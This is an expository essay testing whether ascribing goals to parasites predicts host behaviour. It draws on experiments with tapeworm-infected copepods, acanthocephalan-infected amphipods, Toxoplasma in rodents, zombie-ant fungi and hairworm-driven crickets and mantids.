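The tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus* first grows in a copepod, a tiny crustacean, then needs a three-spined stickleback to eat the copepod and a bird to eat the stickleback. *When to Go* (Hammerschmidt, Koch and colleagues, 2009) combined a model with experiments to find the best time for the worm to move from copepod to fish. Worms that moved at about the calculated time did best in the stickleback, reproduced most successfully in the final host and had the fittest offspring. At about the same time, the infected copepods' behaviour changed from making them less likely to be eaten to making them more likely to be eaten.

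This is a better test than checking whether infected copepods act oddly, because the two dates came from different measurements and could have disagreed. The best date came from how well worms did after they left the copepod, and the date of the switch came from how the copepods moved.

The evidence for early caution in the host is stronger than the evidence for later recklessness, according to the blog post *How to optimize host transmission in a complex parasite* (2009). Dianne (2012), in *Caractérisation du rôle du stade non-infectieux du parasite acanthocéphale Pomphorhynchus laevis*, describes the early change, in which copepods with immature worms moved less and took longer to recover after a shock.

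An earlier experiment shows that the forecast can fail badly if it uses the wrong date. Hammerschmidt (2005), in *Host parasite interactions in a cestode with a complex life cycle*, exposed 190 male copepods to one tapeworm larva each and kept 50 others as controls. An observer who did not know each animal's group counted its hops for a minute, three times a day, on six days between two days before exposure and eleven days after. The measurements before exposure mattered because active copepods are more likely to swallow a larva. By the end, 54 infected copepods, 67 that had resisted infection and 35 controls were still alive.

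Hammerschmidt expected infected copepods to speed up from about day 5 or 6, when the larva grows an appendage called the cercomer and starts to become infective. Instead, they slowed. They averaged 34 hops a minute before exposure, 19 on day 5 and 11 on day 9, while the controls stayed between 25 and 30 throughout. Copepods that had resisted infection also slowed somewhat, perhaps because fighting off the larva used energy.

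Hammerschmidt offered two explanations for the further drop in infected animals' activity. The worm might have drained their energy, or it might have been manipulating them after all, since a copepod with less energy for escape hops is easier for a fish to catch. The second explanation keeps the supposed goal but reverses its prediction. Slower copepods might now count as evidence that the worm was making its host easier to catch, although before the experiment faster ones would have.

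The later work suggests another explanation, that the worms were not yet ready to leave and the slower copepods were safer. This also came after the data, but it implies that fish should eat fewer copepods with immature worms, which others could check. *When parasites disagree* cites an experiment that found this, and others in which copepods with infective worms were more active and easier prey. So the goal did lead to a correct forecast, but only once researchers knew more about the worm's development than whether the larva had grown the right appendage.

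Copepods normally sit and wait for food but start searching when they are hungry, so an infected copepod that speeds up may just be short of energy. Hammerschmidt fed the animals the day before each count to reduce this effect. In a second experiment in the same thesis, infected copepods stored more orange droplets from around the time the cercomer formed, which should make them more visible to sticklebacks. At roughly the same age, infected copepods also moved less, which might hide them. An agent with a single goal shouldn't cause both changes, so one could be a by-product, though only 32 infected animals survived to the end of the colour experiment.

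The roundworm *Camallanus lacustris*, which uses the same copepod, provides a second test of the forecast. It becomes infective about 11 days after infection. *Inter- and intraspecific conflicts between parasites over host manipulation* reports that infected copepods were less active than healthy ones from day 2 to day 10. They also waited longer to move again after a simulated attack, most clearly from day 4 to day 8. Once the worm was infective, copepods became slightly more active and recovered slightly faster, according to the review *Conflicts over host manipulation between different parasites and pathogens* (Hafer, 2016). The forecast was right about the direction of both effects, but as with the tapeworm, the early protective effect was clearer than the later one.

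### Thorny-headed worms in amphipods

Less movement does not prove that predators eat fewer hosts. In 2011 Dianne and colleagues tested predation directly with *Pomphorhynchus laevis*, an acanthocephalan, or thorny-headed worm. It grows in *Gammarus pulex*, a small, shrimp-like freshwater amphipod, and reproduces in fish. The team exposed 2,515 amphipods to the worm's eggs. About six weeks later they could see immature larvae through the skin of the infected animals. They tested some of these hosts within a day and others two weeks after the larvae had become infective.

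In the first test, the team put ten amphipods of the same infection status into a tank with a hollow brick for shelter. They counted the animals outside the brick every 30 seconds for five minutes, then added either plain water or water that had held trout, and counted again. Groups with immature worms hid more than healthy groups, and groups with infective worms hid less. The smell of trout drove healthy amphipods into the shelter but had no clear effect on those with infective worms.

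Cohen's d was −5.0 for immature worms and +4.8 for infective ones, with positive values meaning more time in the open. These values are so large partly because each data point was a group of ten animals, and averages of ten vary much less than individuals do. If the ten had behaved independently, a d of 5 for groups would correspond to about 1.6 for single animals, which is still large. But amphipods tend to gather together, so this conversion is uncertain. The d for infective worms could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 7.6, because there were only ten groups of infected animals at that stage.

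The second test used live trout. Each fish could hunt 14 infected and 26 healthy amphipods in a tank with the same kind of shelter. The team scored each fish's choices on an index from 0 (it ate only healthy prey) to 1 (it ate only infected prey), with 0.5 meaning no preference. The 95 per cent interval was 0.22 to 0.47 for prey with immature worms and 0.82 to 0.95 for prey with infective ones. An amphipod with an immature worm was therefore between about 0.3 and 0.9 times as likely to be eaten as a healthy one, while an amphipod with an infective worm was roughly 5 to 19 times as likely.

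The evidence for exposure is much firmer than the evidence for protection. Six of the 14 trout in the trials with immature worms ate too few amphipods to be included, even though the team gave them three hours instead of 90 minutes. The remaining eight gave a p-value of 0.035 in a one-sided test, which considers only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would have given about 0.07. Still, the results of the shelter test and the trout trials were both in the direction the goal predicted.

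An earlier study had found no sign that the same worm protects its host. Amphipods with immature worms avoided light exactly as much as healthy ones. But healthy amphipods already spent all their time in the dark, so this measure could not have shown a parasite making them more cautious. Detecting protection requires a behaviour in which healthy hosts still take some risks.

The protective half also has a rival explanation, because hiding from trout is good for the amphipod too. Dianne argues that the infected animals hid more than was good for them, since they hid whether or not the water smelled of trout, and they couldn't look for food or mates while sheltering. In a follow-up experiment with single animals, healthy amphipods spent less time under cover when the food was outside, but ones infected with immature worms didn't. The infected animals also ate less. Yet their stores of fat,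 sugar and glycogen matched those of healthy animals, so the hiding did them no visible harm. The hiding might even be the host's own way of saving energy when infection has reduced its appetite.

The reversal is harder to explain as a defence, since leaving the shelter with a trout nearby doesn't help an amphipod. But the experiment tested amphipods well before and well after the worm became infective, so it supports the order of the two changes but doesn't show whether the switch comes on the best day.

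### A fish that gets no protection

*Schistocephalus solidus* also needs time to grow in its second host, the stickleback, before it can survive in a bird. As in the copepod, the supposed goal therefore predicts that immature worms will protect the host from predators and infective ones will expose it to them. Hafer's review lists no protective effect of immature worms in sticklebacks, so the first prediction fails, although infective worms do make the fish take more risks.

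Parker's argument that protection evolves easily makes this more surprising. Immature worms in sticklebacks may be at too little risk for protection to be worthwhile. Or the worm may never have evolved a way to manipulate the fish, and infected sticklebacks may take risks because they are hungry. Hafer (2015) favours the hunger explanation in *Evolutionary Ecology of Host Manipulation by Parasites*, based on further experiments. Either way, the same goal and reasoning that correctly predicted the worm's effect on copepods would have led a forecaster to the wrong prediction for fish.

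### Ants that let go in the heat

The lancet fluke faces the same timing problem every day. Grazing mammals often feed in the early morning and evening, and strong midday sun could kill an ant clamped to a grass blade. So the goal of reaching a sheep predicts that infected ants will climb the grass in the cool morning and evening and come down in the midday heat.

That was broadly what Gasque and Fredensborg saw in the Danish forest, but it was a weak test because biologists already knew that infected ants come and go. Their study added information about the cue. They observed the ants on 13 days spread over a year and marked 172 of them individually to track when each one attached and let go. They compared this with temperature, humidity, time of day and estimated sunlight. Infected ants were mostly attached when it was cool and humid, and temperature mattered most of the factors measured.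 Many ants stayed attached all day when it was cool, but on warm days they let go and seemed to behave normally.

Two versions of the goal can lead to different predictions for cool days. Someone who assumed only that the fluke wants its ant on the grass at feeding time would have wrongly expected the ants to come down at noon as usual. Someone who also assumed that the fluke needs a living ant could have done better, because without the heat there is less reason to come down. But an ant that hangs from a leaf all day can't feed, which is also bad for a fluke that needs it alive, and the goal gives no way to weigh the ant's hunger against a few extra hours in which a deer might come by. Someone who knew that the ants respond to temperature could have predicted their behavior without having to weigh the two.

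Suppose cattle come out to graze on an unusually warm evening, when the air is still too warm for infected ants to attach but not warm enough to hurt them. The goal predicts that the ants will climb, while the temperature cue predicts that they will stay down until it cools. The field data favour the cue, since temperature accounted for attachment better than the hour did. Selection can favour a response only to something that affects the ant or the fluke, and no signal from a distant cow does. Temperature usually works as a substitute because it tracks both when grazers feed and the danger to the ant.

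### Flies that die at dusk

The fungus *Entomophthora muscae* infects flies and spreads by shooting spores from their dead bodies. Like *Pandora formicae* in ants, it doesn't need a predator. An observer who took its goal to be spreading spores would expect it to kill the fly somewhere high and around dusk, because nights are usually cooler and more humid than days, which is good for spores. Infected fruit flies do climb, stick themselves down by the mouthparts, raise their wings and die around sunset, typically four to seven days after exposure. The fly climbs only once, unlike an ant infected with the fluke, as the observer would expect from the difference in goals.

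*Neural mechanisms of parasite-induced summiting behavior in "zombie" Drosophila*, a 2023 study by Carolyn Elya and colleagues, examines how this happens. They tracked infected flies automatically and found that the clearest sign of the final climb was a burst of walking that began about two and a half hours before death. By disabling particular nerve cells, they showed that the burst depended on part of the fly's body clock and on cells that connect the brain to a gland that makes juvenile hormone. Blood from climbing flies also set off a burst of walking when injected into flies that were not climbing, so something in the blood seems to act on a pathway the fly already has.

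Nobody could have worked out the clock cells or the hormone gland from the fungus's goal, or even predicted a burst of walking rather than a slow, steady climb, since either could leave the fly high up. Knowing the mechanism also changes the forecast in unusual conditions. On a hot, dry evening, an agent that wanted its spores to survive might keep the fly alive for another day, but a fungus that relies on a daily rhythm would presumably kill it at dusk anyway. In the laboratory, flies die around the time the lights go off, so an experimenter deciding when to watch needs to know the lighting schedule more than the weather that would suit the spores.

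## Does it predict which animal eats the host, or where the host dies?

A worm that can mature only in a duck gains nothing when a trout eats its host. If the worm "wants" a duck to eat the host, infection should make the host easier prey for ducks only, whereas illness alone should make it easier prey for any predator. Researchers call predators like the trout, in which the parasite can't live, "dead-end predators". Counting how many infected hosts dead-end predators eat is therefore a useful test of the goal.

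If an agent steered the host and could smell which predator was nearby, one could also expect it to make the host flee from fish and stay put for ducks.

### Amphipods that rise towards the ducks

The thorny-headed worm *Polymorphus minutus* grows in freshwater amphipods, as the worm in the trout experiments does, but its final hosts are waterbirds. Healthy amphipods keep to the bottom, while infected ones tend to rise towards the surface, where ducks feed. Earlier experiments had suggested that the worm's effects were very precise. Infected amphipods escaped faster than healthy ones from a predatory invertebrate, hid more from fish, and rose when there were predators around in which the worm can't mature. The worm seemed to use the presence of a fish as a cue to send its host up to the birds.

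*Non-Specific Manipulation of Gammarid Behaviour by P. minutus Parasite Enhances Their Predation* (Jacquin, Mori and colleagues, 2014) tested this idea with mallards, which can host the worm, and with sticklebacks and minnows, which can't. The team first put single amphipods into a tank with two arms, one supplied with clean water and the other with water that smelled of fish or of duck. They tested 70 infected and 70 healthy animals with both smells. The infected animals avoided the smell of duck about as much as the healthy ones did, and both groups avoided duck slightly more than fish. Infected amphipods were less active when they smelled fish, which might have been a precaution specific to fish, but this difference disappeared once the team allowed for the time each animal had spent in each arm.

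The next day they scored how high each animal swam, from 10 (always in the bottom quarter of the tank) to 40 (always in the top quarter). Infected amphipods averaged 20.5 and healthy ones 11. Adding the smell of a fish or a duck changed neither score.

The team then set up 12 larger tanks, each with 50 infected and 100 healthy amphipods. Six tanks received a tube of live fish feeding on other amphipods, and six received an empty tube. On average, 49 per cent of the infected animals were near the surface, compared with 18 per cent of the healthy ones, and the fish made no detectable difference. On the fifth day a mallard fed in each tank until it had eaten 50 amphipods, which took 10 to 20 seconds. The ducks ate a disproportionate number of infected animals (p = 0.028), whether or not there were fish in the tube. When the team offered amphipods in dishes of water a centimetre deep, where none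 could be much higher than another, the ducks showed no clear preference. So the ducks seem to have eaten more infected animals because of their position in the water, rather than because of the worm's bright orange colour, which shows through their skin.

The forecast was right about ducks. This experiment couldn't test the "nothing else" part, because the fish never had a chance to eat the infected amphipods. An amphipod near the surface is out of reach of fish that feed on the bottom, so infection may well protect it from them. But Jacquin and colleagues suggest that this protection could be a by-product of the same change that exposes the amphipod to ducks. The forecast about who eats the host could then be correct even if the amphipod responds to ducks and fish in the same way.

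They also suggest that a crude effect might help the worm because waterbirds carry the worm to many lakes and rivers, and an effect that works everywhere may be more useful than one that depends on which fish live there. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and nobody has tested it.

### Cockles that cannot dig

A study in New Zealand did measure what the wrong predators took. The fluke *Curtuteria australis* needs an oystercatcher or another shorebird to eat the cockle it lives in. Cockles normally lie under one to three centimetres of sand. The larvae collect in the foot, the muscular organ a cockle digs with, and are most crowded at its tip. A heavily infected foot is short and grips badly. Cockles sometimes surface to escape a disturbance, and a heavily infected one then has trouble digging back in. Birds eat exposed cockles at five to seven times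 the rate of buried ones.

Mouritsen and Poulin (2003), in *Parasite-induced trophic facilitation exploited by a non-host predator*, collected about 35 cockles from each of three positions in Otago Harbour. They found fresh bites in the feet of 83 per cent of exposed cockles, 38 per cent of half-buried ones and 14 per cent of buried ones. An underwater camera showed that a small fish called the spotty did most of the biting. Over 52 minutes, spotties made about four feeding attempts a minute on a patch where the researchers had laid out some 200 cockles, but only three in total on the bare patch beside it. The fish usually leave the cockle alive but bite off part of its foot, often the tip, which holds most of the fluke's larvae. The fluke can't live in spotties.

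The researchers estimated that the fish had eaten 17.1 per cent of the larvae in exposed cockles, whelks up to another 3.7 per cent, and birds 2.5 per cent. So the fish and whelks, which are dead ends for the parasite, ate up to about eight larvae for every one that reached a bird. The figures for whelks and birds cover about 18 days, the average time a cockle takes to regrow its foot and bury itself again, and they depend on feeding rates that were then unpublished.

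The fish might have stranded the cockles in the first place, since a cockle with a bitten foot can't dig either. Mouritsen and Poulin checked this by looking at exposed cockles that no fish had recently bitten. These had more larvae than buried cockles, which suggests that the fluke was the original cause, though there were only six such cockles.

The "nothing else" prediction clearly fails here. It is harder to say whether the fluke still benefits, and the researchers think that depends on what the birds eat. In the Avon-Heathcote Estuary, cockles make up 90 to 95 per cent of the oystercatchers' diet. The birds there will presumably eat about as many cockles whether or not any are exposed, so the fish only destroy larvae that might have reached the birds. In Otago Harbour, the birds seem to live mainly on other prey and take exposed cockles as an easy extra, so exposure puts more flukes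 into birds.

The argument about the estuary is about the fluke population as a whole, but selection depends on how well flukes do relative to each other. Even if birds ate a fixed number of cockles, flukes in exposed cockles could do better than flukes in buried ones, as long as the birds picked the exposed cockles first.

### Rodents and the smell of cats

*Toxoplasma gondii* reproduces sexually only in cats. Healthy rats avoid the smell of cats even if they have never met one, but infected rats approach it. *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways in Brains of Toxoplasma gondii* (House, Vyas and Sapolsky, 2011) reports that infection doesn't change rats' responses to the smell of other predators, or their behaviour in tests of smell, social behaviour, fear or anxiety. It also reports that, in rats exposed to cat odour, infection changed activity in brain regions involved in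 innate defensive behaviour. These results fit the forecast almost perfectly, since infected rats lose their fear of the one predator that the parasite needs.

Mice seem to be different. Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues concluded in *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii* (2020) that infected mice lose their fear of predators in general, and linked this to brain inflammation. The review *Comprehensive analysis of Toxoplasma gondii migration routes and tissue dissemination* describes infected mice as less anxious and more eager to explore. They lose their aversion to cues from foxes and rats as well as cats, though their sociability and short-term memory seem normal. The changes are stronger in mice with more cysts, the capsules in which the parasite persists in the brain. Weakened strains of *Toxoplasma* and the related parasite *Neospora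 caninum* form far fewer cysts and have milder effects.

The effect grows with the number of cysts and extends to foxes, roughly as one would expect if the mice were simply ill. An anti-inflammatory drug, guanabenz, also reduces the behavioural changes, according to the review *Behavioral biology of Toxoplasma gondii infection*. But the review gives two reasons to doubt that inflammation explains everything. Some strains that don't form lasting cysts in the mouse brain still change behaviour. Researchers have also reversed the changes by blocking molecular effects of infection in small regions of the brain, which is unlikely to have affected the number of cysts. The review suggests that infection may have specific effects in some host species and general effects in others.

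If so, an observer could not have predicted from the goal which species would show which effect, because the parasite needs a cat in both cases. Even in rats, the effect may not be specific to cats. *Host Manipulation by Parasites* (2016) lists greater general activity among the changes in infected rats, and an active rat is presumably easier for any predator to notice. Researchers have also linked infection to bolder behaviour in hyenas and wolves.

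These experiments measured how rodents respond to smells, not which predators eat them. On a farm with many cats and few foxes, a mouse that had lost all caution would still usually be eaten by a cat. A general effect on behaviour can therefore have a fairly specific result, depending on which predators hunt nearby.

### Wasting four hosts in five

Some parasites come close to the simple forecast. Seppälä studied flukes that cloud the eyes of fish and need a bird to eat the fish. In the laboratory, fish with more clouding were easier to catch, but infection did not make them more likely to fall prey to other fish. A field experiment with wild birds did not confirm that infected fish are easier prey for birds, possibly because the set-up made all the fish unnaturally easy to catch. Mouritsen and Poulin cite an experiment in which a fluke made mosquito larvae easier prey for rodents that can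 host it, but not for guppies. They point out that guppies don't normally meet these larvae in the wild, so selection would not have favoured a difference.

Other parasites don't discriminate between predators in this way. Sticklebacks with the tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus* change their behaviour in the same way whether the predator is a bird, which can host the worm, or a fish, which can't. Jacquin and colleagues say that examples of non-specific manipulation outnumber specific ones, though researchers have paid much less attention to protection from predators that can't host the parasite, which is half of what makes an effect specific. Estimates pooled by type of predator would better show how common each kind of manipulation is.

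In 2008 the biologists Otto Seppälä and Jukka Jokela published a model that addresses the problem of dead-end predators. It shows that manipulation can evolve even if it exposes the host to the wrong predators, as long as the host's risk of being eaten was low to begin with. As in the model by Parker and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether manipulation raises the parasite's chance of reaching the right predator.

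The table gives an invented example. It shows what eventually happens to hosts in two places, one with few predators and one with many.

| Place | Manipulation | Right predator | Dead-end predators | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few predators | No | 5% | 10% | 85% |
| Few predators | Yes | 15% | 60% | 25% |
| Many predators | No | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Many predators | Yes | 20% | 79% | 1% |

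When predators are scarce, four out of five of the manipulated hosts that are eaten go to dead-end predators, in which the parasite cannot complete its life cycle. Manipulation still triples the parasite's chance of success, because most hosts would otherwise have died uneaten. When predators are common, manipulation cuts the chance of success from 30 to 20 per cent, because dead-end predators catch many hosts that the right predator would have caught later.

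The manipulation is equally strong in both places. It multiplies the daily risk from the right predator by about 10 and the daily risk from dead-end predators by about 20. In general, let d be the daily risk from dead-end predators and o the daily risk of dying in any other way without being caught by the right predator. If manipulation multiplies the right predator's risk by x and the dead-end predators' risk by y, and leaves o unchanged, it pays when

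(x − 1) × o > (y − x) × d

The left side grows with the number of hosts that would have died uneaten. The right side grows with the number of dead-end predators and with how much more the manipulation helps them than it helps the right predator. If it helps them no more than the right predator (y is no larger than x), any increase in x benefits the parasite, provided that some hosts would have died uneaten.

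The cockle figures allow a similar rough calculation. Exposed cockles pass 2.5 per cent of their larvae to birds in 18 days. Buried cockles, at a fifth to a seventh of that rate, would pass on about 0.4 per cent. So exposure gets about two percentage points more of the larvae into birds in that time, but loses about 21 points to fish and whelks. Some of those lost larvae would have reached a bird later if their cockle had stayed buried, so exposure helps the fluke only if each one's chance of doing so was below about 9 per cent. At 0.4 per cent every 18 days, a buried larva would reach that chance in about a year. Whether exposure helps therefore depends on how long larvae and cockles normally survive, which can't be worked out from what the fluke "wants".

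The reply is consistent with the attributed goal, but not with the original forecast that other predators would not benefit. A parasite that "wanted" to reach a duck should accept many wasted hosts if that improved its odds. The remaining forecast, that the right predator will catch more infected hosts than before, is weaker, and plain illness also predicts it.

The model predicts that crude manipulation, which attracts every predator in the area, should be found in parasites whose hosts usually die uneaten. Parasites whose hosts mostly end up in the right predator anyway should have either a specific effect or none. A biologist could test this by measuring the fates of uninfected hosts before looking at what infection does.

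### A parasite with nothing to gain from any predator

Some parasites complete their development in a single host and don't need anything to eat it. For them, the goal predicts that infection will make the host safer from every predator.

Soghigian and colleagues tested this with *Ascogregarina barretti*, a single-celled gut parasite of mosquito larvae that live in water-filled tree holes. The parasite leaves when the larva becomes an adult. The main predator in the experiment was the larva of another mosquito, *Toxorhynchites rutilus*, which waits for prey to come near and often strikes when they thrash. The team put 12 young larvae into each cup, with or without a predator, and counted the survivors every day for 10 days. Most treatments had 10 cups.

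With a predator present, infected groups died off about 30 per cent more slowly than uninfected ones (a rate of 0.059 against 0.085). Without a predator, infection made no clear difference. So the forecast was right about the rate, but the benefit was modest, and by the tenth day the numbers of survivors in infected and uninfected groups no longer differed reliably. The team found no sign of the parasite in the guts of dissected predators, which supports the assumption that being eaten is a dead end for the parasite.

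In a second experiment, the researchers filmed larvae in cups with a square of black plastic for shelter. Infected larvae thrashed less and spent more time on or under the shelter. The effect was the same in clean water and in water that carried traces of a feeding predator, so nothing suggests that it is a response to danger. The researchers think infected larvae may just be hungrier. Larvae don't thrash while they browse for food, and the shelter gives them more surface to browse on. Selection could still have favoured that hunger, but the experiment doesn't show that it has.

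As with the amphipods that hid from trout, we would expect the same behaviour if the host were defending itself. Here the host and parasite have the same interests until the larva becomes an adult, so no later reversal helps to tell the two explanations apart. A goal they share can predict the behaviour correctly without showing which of them causes it.

Behaviour that looks safer doesn't always protect the host either. Soghigian and colleagues cite experiments on another mosquito, in which larvae infected with a parasitic worm dived less and stayed still more often. The same kind of predator caught them as often as it caught healthy larvae.

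### Ants that die 25 centimetres up

The fungus *Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* doesn't need a predator to eat its host. It kills an ant, grows a stalk from the back of the ant's head and shoots spores from it. The test here is whether the attributed goal predicts where the ant dies.

*The Life of a Dead Ant* (Andersen, Gerritsma and colleagues, 2009) reports on the fungus in a Thai forest, where its main host is a carpenter ant that nests in the canopy. The dead ants hung an average of 25 centimetres above the soil. All of them were on the undersides of leaves, 98 per cent had bitten into a vein, and most were on the north-northwest side of the plant. An observer who knew only that the fungus "wants" its spores to reach other ants might have guessed the treetops instead. The one nest the researchers collected was about 15 metres up, and in three months they found only three ant trails on the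 ground.

The guess leaves out the time the fungus needs to grow. The fungus takes at least a week after the ant dies to start forming the structures that release its sexual spores, and fungi of this kind need very humid air and moderate temperatures. The team found that the air was cooler and more humid within a metre of the ground than at five metres and above. But on the ground itself, rain and scavengers can remove the ant, and the fungus has to release its heavy spores from some height to spread them.

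To test whether the position mattered, the team moved freshly killed ants on which the fungus was already growing. They placed 16 on the ground, and 14 disappeared within a day. The other two grew abnormal fungus and disappeared within five days. The team raised seven more, still on their leaves, to a platform 15 metres up. None of these disappeared, but their fungus also grew abnormally and had stopped growing by the end of the second week without producing a stalk. The team described normal growth from photographs of 24 dead ants they left in place. It included a stalk about a centimetre long after roughly a week.

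This is unusually direct evidence that the place of death benefits the parasite, and Andersen and colleagues conclude that moving the ants probably reduced the fungus's reproduction to zero. But they didn't take any ants down and put them back at 25 centimetres, so handling may have done some of the harm. The losses on the ground are also weak evidence about the fungus in particular, since all seven uninfected dead ants that the team put there vanished within a day too. The team tried only the ground and 15 metres, so they showed that both are bad places but didn't test whether 25 centimetres is better than 50 or 100. Nobody has shown that the north-northwest side helps the fungus either.

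The fungus also infects some ants of another genus, *Polyrhachis*, which made up about 3 per cent of its victims there. These died at an average height of 78 centimetres, and their heights varied much more. A fungus choosing the best place for its spores would have no obvious reason to choose differently, or less carefully, in a different ant. Andersen and colleagues suggest that the fungus is poorly adapted to a host it seldom meets. That explanation relies on the history of selection rather than on the goal, and it suggests that for other parasites, too, the place of death should vary least in the host they infect most often.

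## Does it predict side effects?

Infection usually changes more about a host than the behaviour that gets the parasite where it needs to go next. Attributing a goal to the parasite can help predict the side effects of reaching that goal, because these depend mainly on where the host ends up. It doesn't help predict effects that neither help nor harm the parasite. It can be badly misleading about effects that harm the parasite, because people expect an agent to avoid them. Hairworms provide examples of all three kinds of effect.

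Hairworms breed in streams and ponds. Their larvae form cysts inside aquatic insects, which carry the cysts onto land when they grow wings. If a cricket or mantid eats one of these insects, a worm can grow to fill most of the new host's body cavity. The adult worm has to get back to water to mate but doesn't need anything to eat its host, so the obvious goal to attribute to it is "wants water".

### Crickets that jump into water

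*Do hairworms (Nematomorpha) manipulate the water seeking behaviour of their terrestrial hosts?* (Thomas, 2002) describes two years of observations at an open-air swimming pool, where insects of nine species jumped in and released worms. In field and laboratory experiments, infected wood crickets were more likely to enter water than uninfected ones. The infected crickets appeared to wander erratically until they came near water, when a second change in behaviour made them go in. They didn't seem to detect water from far away.

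Sanchez, Ponton and colleagues (2008), in *Two steps to suicide in crickets harbouring hairworms*, report that 20 of 41 infected crickets entered the water in the 2002 field experiment. In their own test, each cricket spent 24 hours in a tank with a container of water sunk into the sand. About 82 per cent of 173 infected crickets jumped in, compared with 10 per cent of 158 uninfected ones. But the team caught all the infected crickets in places where uninfected ones don't go, such as car parks and poolsides, so the infected ones were already behaving oddly before the test.

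Coates, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Dehydration does not drive host behavioural manipulation by hairworms*, used house crickets and a different hairworm. In a Y-shaped maze, infected crickets chose the arm with water no more often than chance. Once they reached the water, they were more likely than uninfected crickets to interact with it, and those that did always went right in. Thirsty crickets without worms tended to dip only their heads. So if the worm "wants water", it doesn't seem to get there by making its host thirsty.

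One side effect of the wandering is that infected crickets end up on concrete, which we would not expect if the worm wanted water and knew where to find it. Ponton, Otálora-Luna and colleagues found worms in 69 of 70 crickets collected on concrete around a French forest, whereas usually only about 5 per cent of crickets inside the forest have them (*Water-seeking behavior in worm-infected crickets and reversibility of parasitic manipulation*, 2011). In the laboratory, all the infected crickets walked towards a light at some point, while 52 per cent of uninfected ones never did. Ponds are bright gaps in a dark forest at night, so walking towards light could help a cricket find one, but it could presumably also lead the cricket to a lit building.

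### Food for trout

Anyone who expects infected insects to enter streams can also expect fish to eat some of them. *Nematomorph parasites drive energy flow through a riparian ecosystem* (Sato, Watanabe and colleagues, 2011) describes a Japanese stream where camel crickets and grasshoppers were 20 times as likely to enter the water if they were infected with hairworms. The infected insects supplied 60 per cent of the trout population's energy over the year. The trout grew fastest in autumn, when the worms were driving insects into the stream.

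Worms can have a large effect of this kind even if they infect few insects. Suppose that 5 in every 100 insects have worms, and that each of these is 20 times as likely as an uninfected insect to enter the stream. The 5 infected insects then add as many to the stream, on average, as 100 uninfected ones would. Infected insects make up just over half of those that enter, and the total is nearly double what it would be without worms.

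*A nematomorph parasite explains variation in terrestrial subsidies to trout streams* (Sato, Watanabe and colleagues, 2011) compared nine streams and found that trout ate more crickets and grasshoppers where the stream had more hairworms, but not where more camel crickets lived around it. This also suggests that the worms cause the difference. The correlation is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because the streams differed in other ways, including forest type, and those in conifer plantations had fewer worms than those in natural forest.

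In the field experiment in *Nematomorph parasites indirectly alter the food web and ecosystem function of streams* (2012), fish ate fewer stream-bed invertebrates when crickets were available. This indirectly reduced the algae on the stream bed, and leaves broke down slightly faster.

The goal accounts only for the start of this chain. Uninfected crickets that fell into the stream would presumably feed trout just as well, so the later steps depend on ecology rather than on what the worm "wants". Over several years, well-fed trout might even become more numerous and eat more stream-bed invertebrates, not fewer. The goal also doesn't predict that the insects would supply 60 per cent of the trout's energy rather than 6 per cent.

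Trout that eat the crickets can also swallow the worms. Sato (2011), in *Adult hairworms face the risk of ingestion by stream salmonids*, found adult hairworms in 18 of 187 trout, all of which had also eaten the worms' cricket hosts. Some swallowed worms escape through the predator's mouth, nose or gills. In an experiment described in National Geographic's *The Great Escape*, researchers watched 477 attacks on infected crickets, and worms escaped in 18 per cent of cases with trout and 35 per cent with frogs. Ponton, Lebarbenchon and colleagues (2006), in *Hairworm anti-predator strategy*, found no sign that worms had fewer offspring after escaping from bass, but the counts varied so much that the experiment could have missed a large reduction.

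These losses, like those of flukes to dead-end predators, are only weak evidence against the goal, since a worm that stays on land can't breed at all. Leaving the forest early may involve a similar trade-off. Sanchez and colleagues put some crickets in water as soon as they caught them and kept others for up to three weeks first. Among pairs of worms that bred, those that emerged at once produced about 39,000 larvae on average, compared with 144,000 for those that emerged after a week and 42,000 after three weeks. A worm whose cricket found water immediately would therefore lose most of its potential offspring.

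The researchers suggest that an early start still helps the worms because ponds are scarce and the breeding season is short. They also say the wandering could just be an early sign of the cricket's body breaking down. Showing that the early start does the worms more good than harm would require evidence that worms whose hosts set out later do worse on average, or that hosts start wandering later where ponds have long been common.

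### Roads that look like ponds

Other harmful effects don't bring the worm closer to water. The best evidence comes from hairworms in mantids that live in trees. Light reflected from water is partly polarised, with its waves vibrating mostly horizontally. In 2021, Obayashi and colleagues tested whether infected mantids are attracted to such light.

According to Kobe University, researchers put each mantid in the middle of a cylinder with polarised light at one end and unpolarised light at the other, and noted its position after ten minutes. More infected than uninfected mantids chose horizontally polarised light, especially when it was bright. Vertically polarised light attracted neither group. The team then released infected mantids into a tree between two pools, one reflecting dim but strongly polarised light and the other brighter but weakly polarised light. Of the 16 that entered the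 water, 14 chose the dim pool. Random choice would produce a split at least this uneven only about 0.4 per cent of the time.

Later work found a reason this preference would help the worm. In *A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite*, Sawada, Sato and colleagues (2024) measured the degree of polarisation of light from 30 bodies of water. It averaged 38 per cent in permanent waters and 13 per cent in those that dry up, where the worm's young may die. In a greenhouse with four pools, infected mantids entered the more strongly polarising pools more often. So far, the light response is what one would expect from an agent that wanted permanent water.

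But asphalt roads also polarise light, by an average of 30 per cent. Sawada and colleagues calculated that a body of water is more likely than not to be permanent if it polarises light by more than 23 per cent. If the measurements roughly follow bell curves, a mantid that entered everything above that value would enter about 93 per cent of permanent waters, 19 per cent of temporary ones and three-quarters of asphalt roads. Real mantids probably don't use such a sharp cutoff, but the calculation shows how a good rule for choosing ponds can fail on roads.

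In Taiwan and Japan, more than 80 per cent of the mantids that the team collected on asphalt had hairworms, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of those in trees. If the trees represent the whole population, an infected mantid was at least 16 times as likely as an uninfected one to turn up on a road. Infected mantids might leave the trees and wander anywhere, so the team tested whether asphalt attracts them by putting panels of asphalt and of cement in different colours in a greenhouse. Infected mantids walked on the asphalt more often. In Osaka, the team found more than 100 dead worms along about 500 metres of road in each of two years, but they don't know whether such losses are reducing the worm population.

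The table compares what an observer could expect from the goal alone with what they could expect from the light response.

| Effect on infected mantids | "It wants water" | Light response |
|---|---|---|
| They enter ponds, where fish may eat them | Yes | Yes |
| They prefer permanent ponds to temporary ones | Yes | Yes |
| They choose a dim pool over a bright one | No forecast | Yes, if it polarises light more |
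| They enter water around midday | No forecast | Partly, since bright light strengthens the response |
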